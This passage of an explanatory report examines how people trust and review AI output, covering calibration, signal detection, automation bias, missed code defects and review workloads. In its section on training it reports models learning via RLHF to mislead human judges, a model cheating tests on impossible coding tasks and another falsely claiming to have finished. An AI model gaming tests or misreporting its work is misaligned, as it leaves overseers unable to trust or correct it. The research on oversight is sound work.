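Vafa and colleagues tested eight real models for this effect. Their score is higher when people are confident on questions a model gets right and doubtful on questions it gets wrong, and errors count more heavily for cautious users. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1, for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, but the worst, 0.379, for a user who requires 99% confidence. The gap at that level was small, though, as the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored only 0.392.

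That is weak evidence that GPT-4 was worse for cautious users. The gap is small, and the beliefs were BERT's predictions for people who had seen only one answer, whereas real users see many. The researchers also adjusted each model's score for how many questions it got wrong, so at the 99% level the score mostly reflects how much people doubted the wrong answers. Larger models generally make fewer errors, so GPT-4 could still have given cautious users fewer wrong answers.

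This comparison used old models, and researchers don't appear to have repeated it with current ones. Its findings about people may stay valid longer, because participants judged an unnamed model and their generalisations didn't depend on what GPT-4 could do.

### Expecting one general ability

People also have expectations before they see any answers. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person. On average, those who received no feedback expected the AI to score 3.0 points more than themselves, and another person to score 0.8 points more.

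The other participants saw the actual scores after every set. Kelly and colleagues chose AI systems whose results on each topic resembled those of the people in the study, so participants had little reason to judge the two differently. They still expected an AI's abilities in the four topics to be more closely related than a person's. When a weak AI scored below expectations, they lowered their estimates for every topic, including two in which they had already underestimated it. After 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

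An auditor or reviewer with this expectation would rely too much on an AI in its weak subjects and too little in its strong ones. The expectation can be consistent with the finding by Vafa and colleagues that most answers change no beliefs about other questions. One answer about a sitcom is very little evidence of how good the whole system is, and a score on 12 questions is more, so participants could reasonably ignore the answer and still generalise from the score.

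The experiment took place in January 2023, with language models older than ChatGPT and participants who had little experience of chatbots, so its specific numbers probably don't describe people's expectations today. Because the experiment matched its AI systems to people, it also shows what people expect of an AI with human-like strengths, but shows little about how they judge an AI with more uneven strengths.

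### Expecting an AI to choose as people do

Some tasks people give AI have no correct answer, such as deciding how much risk to take with someone's money. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a January 2025 experiment in which 300 people made nine economic choices. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for predictions within 10% of GPT-4o's average choice.

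In all nine tasks, participants' average prediction of the AI's choice was much closer to the average human choice than to what the AI chose. In one task, participants could share 100 tokens with a stranger. On average, they gave 27 and predicted that the AI would give 32, but GPT-4o gave 49. In another, they could bet any part of 100 tokens on a 35% chance of tripling the stake. On average, they bet 32 and predicted that the AI would bet 36, but GPT-4o bet 12.

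Participants also assumed that the AI would share their tastes. Someone who gave away ten tokens more than average in the sharing task predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. Generous participants also predicted more generosity in a new version of the task that they hadn't played, so they weren't simply repeating their earlier answers. In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices, and found that they projected their own preferences about as strongly. Participants with more experience of AI tools projected about as much as others and predicted no more accurately.

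He and colleagues show mathematically that such beliefs can make a better AI harmful. Suppose a person's own rule of thumb is off by 2 units and the AI's choices are off by 5, but the person perceives only half of the AI's error. They think the AI is off by 2.5, so they keep using the rule of thumb. If an upgrade reduces the AI's error to 3, they think it is off by only 1.5 and let it decide, which raises the actual error from 2 to 3.

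GPT-4o answered without reasoning first, and newer models may choose quite differently, so the gap between people's predictions and AI choices could be larger or smaller now. The finding that people project their own tastes onto an AI depends less on the model tested, because people with different tastes made different predictions about the same system and could do the same with any other.

### How wording affects trust

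A language model calculates probabilities for its possible answers, but the user normally sees only text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the model's uncertainty this text conveys to users. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The 301 participants read each question with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Most lacked the knowledge to judge the answer, so they had to rely on how it sounded.

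Steyvers and colleagues measured two gaps. The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's own. In an illustration from the paper, the model gives its answer a probability of 46% and the reader gives it 95%. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader who is 80% confident in every answer would be well calibrated if 80% of them were right, but wouldn't know which ones to check.

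When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less reliably than the models' internal probabilities did. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. The models then wrote explanations that opened by expressing low, medium or high confidence. When that wording matched the model's internal probability, participants overestimated accuracy less and came closer to the models' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

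The size of the overestimate is partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. In ordinary use, the same level of trust would often be more accurate. The effect of a justification's length doesn't depend on the choice of questions, and it matters to reviewers because a long justification can make an answer seem better checked than it is.

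A replication with current models would need to measure readers' confidence as well as the models'. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) measures the models' confidence and finds that recent models are still overconfident on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest, though reasoning models give more nuanced estimates. If developers matched the wording of answers to this confidence, readers would still trust the answers to hard questions too much.

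## Why reviewers miss errors that are in front of them

Each review of an AI system's work ends in a decision to accept or reject one output. Psychologists analyse such decisions with *signal detection theory*, which separates two reasons for missing an error. A reviewer may be unable to tell the bad output from a good one, or may notice something odd but not find it odd enough to reject the output.

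The theory assumes that every output arouses a certain amount of suspicion. Bad outputs arouse more on average, but the amounts vary, so some good outputs look worse than some bad ones. *Sensitivity*, written *d*′, is the distance between the average for good outputs and the average for bad ones, in standard deviations. The *decision threshold*, written *c*, is the amount of suspicion at which the reviewer starts rejecting. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for good and bad outputs, then

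*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)],

where *H* is the detection rate and *F* is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A threshold of 0 lies midway between the two averages, and a positive one means that the reviewer leans towards accepting.

The earlier example of 1,000 reports, 20 with a serious error, shows how much the threshold matters. The table assumes a sensitivity of 2, at which a threshold of 1.25 gives the 40% detection rate from that example.

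| Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | Sound reports rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 3 | 155 | 158 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 6 | 65 | 71 |
| 1.25 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Rejects nothing | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The reviewer's ability to tell reports apart stays the same, but the number of errors caught ranges from 17 to none, depending on where the threshold is set. A reviewer who only wanted to make fewer wrong decisions would do better to reject nothing than to use any of the three thresholds.

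The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. To keep the total cost as low as possible, the reviewer should reject a report only if its signs are more than

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)

times as common among bad reports as among good ones, where *p* is prevalence. At 2% prevalence and equal costs, that is 49 times. If a missed error costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, the figure falls to 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 0. Leaning towards acceptance is therefore reasonable when errors are rare and cheap, but not when they are rare and expensive.

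### When errors are rare

People lean towards accepting what they review when errors are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search for a target and varied how often it was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

A change of threshold alone can produce a rise of that size. If people also initially gave false alarms 7% of the time, their sensitivity was about 3 and their threshold was 0. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would increase misses to 30% and cut false alarms to less than 1%, with no loss of sensitivity.

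Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, checked this explanation against 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds shifted towards answering "nothing there" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity changed by 0.13, which is indistinguishable from no change. The true shift in threshold is probably smaller than 1.8, because the largest shifts came from small studies, a common sign that journals favour striking results. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the qualifying comparisons.

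Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security staff. The targets these professionals look for can be far rarer than those in most experiments. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America are likely to have it.

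The effect was stronger in experiments that told people after every decision whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who are repeatedly told nothing was there learn to expect nothing. Many people who review AI work never learn which errors they missed, so their thresholds may move less than thresholds did in the laboratory. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and counted more borderline cases as members of a category once real members became rare. A reviewer who did this would start to flag trivial faults.

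Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Such lapses should also make people worse at telling targets from other objects, which is hard to reconcile with the stable sensitivity that Caruso and colleagues found. The difference matters in practice because a stricter instruction might correct a threshold but would do little for someone whose mind has wandered.

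These experiments only partly resemble AI review, because the people in them know they are looking for a letter, a knife or a tumour. A reviewer who doesn't know what kind of error to expect may have almost no sensitivity to it, and then no threshold for flagging errors works well.

### Relying on a system that is usually right

People who monitor machines can also miss errors because the machine has already offered an answer. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the less its operator knows about the current situation and the less prepared they are to step in. This awareness can lapse within a single shift, and the operator's skills may also fade over time.

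Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, connects two forms of this problem. Complacency means monitoring a system less because it has been reliable. Automation bias means accepting a system's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. The review traces both to how people divide their attention and reports them among experts as well as beginners.

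*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias leads clinicians to make. They may follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, or fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. Researchers call these commission and omission errors. The same terms are also used for errors in AI output, but here they refer to what the person does.

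In signal detection terms, a complacent reviewer gathers less evidence, which lowers sensitivity. Trust in the system can also raise the reviewer's threshold for flagging an error, so complacency and rare errors can worsen each other's effects.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

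A randomised trial has since tested physicians who use a language model. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, recruited in Pakistan, had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

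NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians averaged 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the flawed advice lowered scores only on the three cases where it appeared, the drop averaged about 28 points per case.

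As these sources describe them, neither experiment compares wrong advice with no advice. Some of the gap in the physicians' scores may therefore come from the help that good advice gave one group, rather than from wrong advice misleading the other. That help is unlikely to explain the whole result for inexperienced radiologists, who would presumably get more than one mammogram in five right on their own. It is less clear how much of the gap in the physicians' trial was due to automation bias.

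Both experiments also included far more errors than a good AI system would make. That could have made participants more suspicious than they would be at work. If so, they would miss an even larger share of real errors. Using a newer model doesn't change this kind of test much, since researchers plant the errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, researchers planted errors in advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they also saw accuracy ratings. This suggests that physicians without the ratings overlooked errors they were able to find.

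Evidence from actual care is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't, so the physicians don't seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

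### Programmers who checked and still missed the defect

The medical experiments measure what reviewers decided, but not what they did before deciding. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded the checking itself. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom said they had stopped checking closely after a run of good results. One said they mostly looked into a coding agent's work only when it failed.

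In the main experiment, 36 people aged 19 to 35 each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote one function per task, and participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before submitting, they had to run automatic checks on the code and get a pass. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

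Each participant received correct code in two tasks. In two others, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the stated requirements. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem.

One task was to calculate how much each club member owed. The silent defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a total other than zero.

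Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager would have learned very little by asking how sure they were.

Dissanayake and colleagues worked out where each attempt broke down:

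| What happened in the 43 missed tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced any evidence of the defect. A threshold that leans towards acceptance can't directly explain these misses, because the participant had nothing suspicious to accept or reject. The rarity of errors can't explain them either, since two thirds of the tasks began with defective code. In most cases the participants had checked, but not in a way that could have exposed the defect. Some had asked the agent to check its own work or to handle unusual inputs, without working out which inputs mattered.

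Participants may also have missed defects because they stopped searching too soon. Wolfe and colleagues' account of visual search includes a *quitting threshold*, which is how long someone searches before concluding that nothing is there. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But the longer time includes fixing and retesting the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of searching would have revealed the defects they missed.

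The detection rate also depended on the defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed the billing error, but only one of 12 fixed an error in a timetable, where the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" and so merged two classes if one began just as the other ended. Average confidence was high in both tasks, at 4.5 and 4.1. A different set of six defects could easily have produced an overall rate well above or below 39%.

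Participants who knew more Python fixed more of the silent defects. Self-rated beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough, since there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend fits the idea that finding a defect requires knowing what could go wrong. The share fixed did not rise with experience using AI agents, although a study of 36 people could miss a modest benefit. Regular use may teach people how to get work out of an agent without teaching them how to inspect that work.

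Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence, but only when compared with their own usual ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed. Across all participants, the share of time without typing was 62% in successful tasks and 43% in unsuccessful ones, perhaps because they spent more of the successful tasks reading or thinking. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished successful tasks from unsuccessful ones.

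After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been correct. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36 before. They made extra checks about as often as before, but understood the results better. One participant said that failing a task they had felt sure about made them suspect a trap. The improvement is encouraging, but the feedback was unusually prompt and complete, and practice with the tasks may explain some of the gain.

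Participants also fixed silent defects more often right after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure renews people's attention, which can fade again after a single success.

The numbers are too small to rely on. The 11 tasks came from six people, so one or two careless participants could account for much of the result. The pattern also doesn't quite fit the explanation that renewed attention fades. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure fixed it 39% of the time. If renewed attention simply faded, the rate should fall back to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. The difference between the two groups remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain it. Dissanayake and colleagues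 call the finding suggestive. The two groups in their figures add up to 13 fixed defects, while the overall rate they report implies 14.

The setting may have made people less careful than they would be at work. The tasks were short and nothing depended on them, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. On the other hand, participants had only a single function to check, with a written list of requirements. A reviewer of a large program has much more to check and often a vaguer idea of what it should do.

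### Errors that training leaves behind

Dissanayake and colleagues chose defects that would pass the checks, but training can favour such errors without anyone choosing them. Developers commonly train language models partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This discourages errors that the raters notice. But an answer with an error they overlook earns as much reward as a correct one, so training does nothing to remove the error.

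Training that removes mostly obvious errors can improve a model while lowering the share of its errors that reviewers catch. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model makes 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. Reviewers catch 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they catch 45 and miss 55. Training then removes 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, leaving 10 obvious and 45 subtle. If reviewers catch each type at the same rate as before, their overall detection rate falls from 45% to about 23%, because most of the remaining errors are subtle. But they now miss only about 43 errors.

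The outcome is worse if training makes errors harder to spot instead of removing them. Suppose the 40 obvious errors that disappeared had become subtle, perhaps because the model had learned to defend wrong answers more persuasively. There would then be 10 obvious errors and 85 subtle ones, and people would miss about 79. Approval ratings would rise in both cases, so we can't tell from them which has happened.

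*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) presents evidence that training a model on human feedback can make its errors harder for people to catch. People had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems. After the training, the model convinced people more often but was no better at the tasks. People also accepted wrong answers more often, with reported increases of 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programming problems. The models were small by current standards and the judges worked under time pressure, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur but not how large it is in current systems.

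Bowkis and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI agents that carry out safety research. They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a weak model reveals about a stronger one. If people approve of wrong conclusions on these tasks, training on their approval teaches agents to reach those conclusions. Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and think further training could make them even harder to spot. Agents can also produce far more research than people, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.

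Bowkis and colleagues cite two developers' reports as evidence that current models already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People caught these errors, however, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors of this kind are still relatively easy to find. They worry most about errors that people miss, which by definition don't appear in such reports, so their case depends mainly on their reasoning about training.

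Mitchell and colleagues describe a danger that begins after a product's release. People who use agents have to approve so many steps that they stop checking them closely. If developers then treat these approvals as signs of success, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make later approvals even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't measure it.

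One reason for doubt is that developers don't train only on human approval. For mathematics and programming, an automatic test or a proof checker can decide whether an answer earns a reward, and fatigue and confident wording don't affect it. This reduces the problem where the test is complete. But tests also have gaps, and training can leave the errors they miss. Such errors would resemble the silent defects in the programming experiment, where passing the checks helped reassure people.

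Approval also shapes human work. Researchers revise the passages that their colleagues criticise and leave the ones that nobody questions, so the errors in a published paper are partly those its reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains undetected errors, and claim only that AI research faces stronger pressure to look right. They also accept that in most fields later experiments or practical use expose many mistakes. A company can usually recover from an error in an AI-written sales report, but they fear catastrophe in safety research because one overconfident conclusion could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

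The people who rate answers during training may have different blind spots from later reviewers. A specialist with the source documents and an hour can catch errors that a hurried rater could not. The selection effect matters most where raters and reviewers share a weakness, such as being more confident in longer explanations, as readers were in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

Evidence from everyday use doesn't show how strong the effect is. Training on approval could explain why most of the failures Potts and Sudhof found in newer models were invisible, but so could developers fixing obvious problems first. Wen and colleagues could distinguish a harmless change in the mix of errors from a harmful one because they measured both how many answers were wrong and how many of the wrong answers people accepted. Repeating their comparison with current models would also require giving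 reviewers a realistic amount of time, since people with only a few minutes may miss errors they would find in an ordinary working day.

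## Checking one piece of AI work, from a document to an agent's record

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of the programmers who missed a silent defect had checked the code, but their checks could not have exposed it. Reviewers are less likely to make this mistake if they work in a fixed order. They first write down what a correct result must contain, before reading the output. They then split the output into checkable claims, trace each claim to its source, run tests that the AI system didn't write, and finally redo part of the work independently.

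Suppose an AI system has summarised a 60-page supply contract for a manager who must decide whether to renew it. Before opening the summary, the reviewer lists what the manager needs to know: the end date, the price, the ways to leave early, the notice period and the limits on liability. The list has to come first because Mitchell and colleagues point out that people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own. A reviewer who starts with the summary may also assume that it covers everything that matters.

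One sentence of the summary reads, "The contract costs about £120,000 over three years, and you can leave at any time." A reviewer who recognises the price might accept the whole sentence. Checking each claim separately against the contract shows that the second is wrong, because the customer can leave only after the first year.

The reviewer needs to check the contract itself, because a quotation or reference from the AI system could also be wrong. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was.

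The three-year price doesn't appear in any clause, so the reviewer has to calculate it. The contract sets a first-year price of £38,400 and raises it by 4% a year. The total is £38,400 + £39,936 + £41,533 = £119,869, so the claim is correct. To check software, the reviewer would run the program on new inputs. Tests written by the AI system are weaker evidence, because if the system misread a requirement, its tests will probably contain the same mistake.

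Finally, the reviewer picks one part of the contract, such as the schedule of charges, and summarises it without looking at the AI's version. This turns up a £6,000 charge for ordering less than a minimum quantity, which the AI summary doesn't mention.

### Finding what is missing

Tracing and testing both start from something in the output, so they can't lead the reviewer to what the output omits. The list can expose some omissions. If the summary leaves out the notice period, the reviewer will catch it because the notice period is on the list. But the minimum-order charge would be on the list only if the reviewer already suspected it existed. Only redoing the work can find an omission the reviewer had no reason to expect.

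The court cases about invented citations involve errors of commission. *From Process to Evidence* cites a database of more than 2,200 incidents of AI hallucination in legal work. Many of these errors probably got through because nobody looked up the cases. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed documents containing invented material even though the law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification.

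New York's model rule for court filings, which judges have been able to adopt since June 2026, requires people who use AI to make sure a filing contains no fabricated cases or statutes. Checking for fabrications wouldn't reveal that a filing leaves out a relevant precedent. *From Process to Evidence* cites a New York judge who sees a major problem with AI-generated filings that ignore controlling appellate decisions.

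Redoing all of the work would cancel most of the benefit of using AI, but redoing part of it can be informative. If a summary has three omissions in random places and the reviewer thoroughly redoes a quarter of the work, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. Finding one is a good reason to redo more, but a clean result is only mildly reassuring, because the reviewer would miss all three omissions about 42% of the time.

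A lawyer who repeats an AI's search for precedents can also estimate how many it missed. Suppose the AI found 18 relevant cases, and the lawyer searches separately and finds 10, of which 8 are on the AI's list. This suggests that the AI finds about 80% of relevant cases. The total would then be about 18 / 0.8 = 22.5, so the AI would have missed four or five cases, including the two that the lawyer found. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the famous cases and miss the obscure ones.

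### When a check is worth its cost

Few reviewers have time to take every step with every output. Whether a particular check is worthwhile depends on the prevalence *p* of the errors it targets, its detection rate *d*, the harm *H* that an uncaught error would cause, and the cost *C* of the check. Without the check, the expected harm is *pH*. With it, an error causes harm only if the check misses it, so the expected harm is *p*(1 − *d*)*H*. The check therefore saves *pdH* on average, and it pays when

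*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*.

The table applies the rule to the contract summary, with invented figures.

| Check | Cost | Prevalence | Detection rate | Harm | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the claim about leaving with its clause | £5 | 3% | 90% | £20,000 | £540 |
| Recalculate the price | £5 | 2% | 95% | £2,000 | £38 |
| Look for spelling mistakes | £10 | 30% | 80% | £10 | £2.40 |
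| Reread the whole contract for omissions | £180 | 5% | 60% | £20,000 | £600 |

The spelling check is the most likely to find something, but it's the only one that costs more than it saves. Rereading the contract saves the most overall, but only about £3 per pound spent, compared with £108 for looking up the clause. A reviewer who can't do every check should start with those that save the most per pound or per minute.

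The rule leaves out false alarms, and the losses they cause should be subtracted from the saving. If two checks target the same errors, the rule also has to be recalculated after each check, because the first leaves fewer errors for the second to find.

People rarely know these quantities for AI systems. *From Process to Evidence* argues that lawyers need to know how often a tool fails, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them, but that existing studies of legal AI measure only the failure rate, for particular tools at a single point in time. The rule can still help when prevalence is unknown. Looking up the clause is worthwhile as long as prevalence is above *C* / (*dH*) = 5 / 18,000, or about 1 in 3,600, so the reviewer can decide to check without knowing whether prevalence is 1% or 5%.

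The same reasoning applies to the decision to use AI at all. Leaving aside the errors a person would make, AI is worth using only if the work it saves outweighs the work of checking and the harm from errors the check misses. If a person could summarise the contract in three hours, and checking the AI's summary properly takes just as long, using AI saves no time. *From Process to Evidence* lists the options for a lawyer in this position. She can decline the task, do it without AI, use AI only for the parts she can verify, pay for a full check, or verify what she can and accept the remaining risk. The last option may leave her liable if something goes wrong.

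### Getting people to check

People may skip a check even when they know it is worthwhile, so researchers have tried several ways to make them do it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested what they call cognitive forcing. They asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some participants had to answer before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Together, these three groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

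However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so staff might look for ways around such a design if an employer introduced it. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others. Answering first takes little effort when the question is which ingredient to replace, but for a 60-page contract, the reviewer would have to write a summary before seeing the AI's. Listing in advance what the summary must contain would take less work, although this experiment didn't test it.

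Explanations of an AI's answers can make people less likely to catch its mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

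Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found conditions in which explanations do help. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. In a hard maze, checking a path that the AI has marked is much quicker than solving the maze, and participants who had this explanation followed wrong advice less often. The benefit depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were. Participants also relied on the AI less blindly when they could earn more for a correct answer.

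In their essay *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), Fok and Weld similarly argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the person verify the answer. Under the cost rule, a useful explanation lowers *C* or raises *d*. A clause number beside each claim in a contract summary does this, because the reviewer can find the clause in seconds. A paragraph on why the AI considers its summary accurate gives the reviewer more to read and nothing to check the summary against. Even clause numbers do little to help the reviewer find omissions, because an omitted point has no claim to attach a number to.

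Planted errors address a different problem, which is that reviewers tend to stop noticing errors when they are rare. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tell the screener that the image was a test. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback. This helped them keep a suitable decision threshold in later periods when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

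An organisation could do the same with AI reports, provided it removes the planted errors before anyone uses the reports. Planting errors also lets it measure the reviewer's detection rate, which it can't do from an ordinary review log. If it plants 30 errors among 1,000 reports and the reviewer catches 12 of them, along with 8 real errors, the detection rate is about 40%, which suggests about 8 / 0.4 = 20 real errors. With only 30 planted errors, the true detection rate could easily be between 25% and 58%, so the number of real errors could be between 14 and 32. The method also assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, but they may well be harder, because people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

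Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of this kind. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request per session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

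Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers also had nothing to lose and were working on code that wasn't theirs, but they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study doesn't show whether planting such commands regularly would have kept them alert.

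### How much reviewers can read

All these methods take time, and AI systems can produce work much faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of *pull requests* (proposed code changes) that each engineer completed, and the company reached it ten months later. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines.

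There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half received an approval without comment, as before. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

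The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, however many were waiting. If the earlier shares also describe early 2025, the number of pull requests with a human comment grew by about two thirds (3.1 × 21 / 39 ≈ 1.7), only slightly more than the number of reviewers did, and the number with no human review grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 / 11).

A reviewer who approves work without comment may still have checked it carefully. In a survey of 239 reviewers described in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), writing feedback ranked lower among the things they spent time on when they reviewed an AI system's work than when they reviewed a person's. Reviewers may leave out some comments because they see no point in giving an AI the advice they would give a colleague.

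He and colleagues also found no sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-authored changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. Human review of some changes may therefore not have been worth the time it took. But these measures leave out unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain, and the study covered only one company, which gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools and may not be typical.

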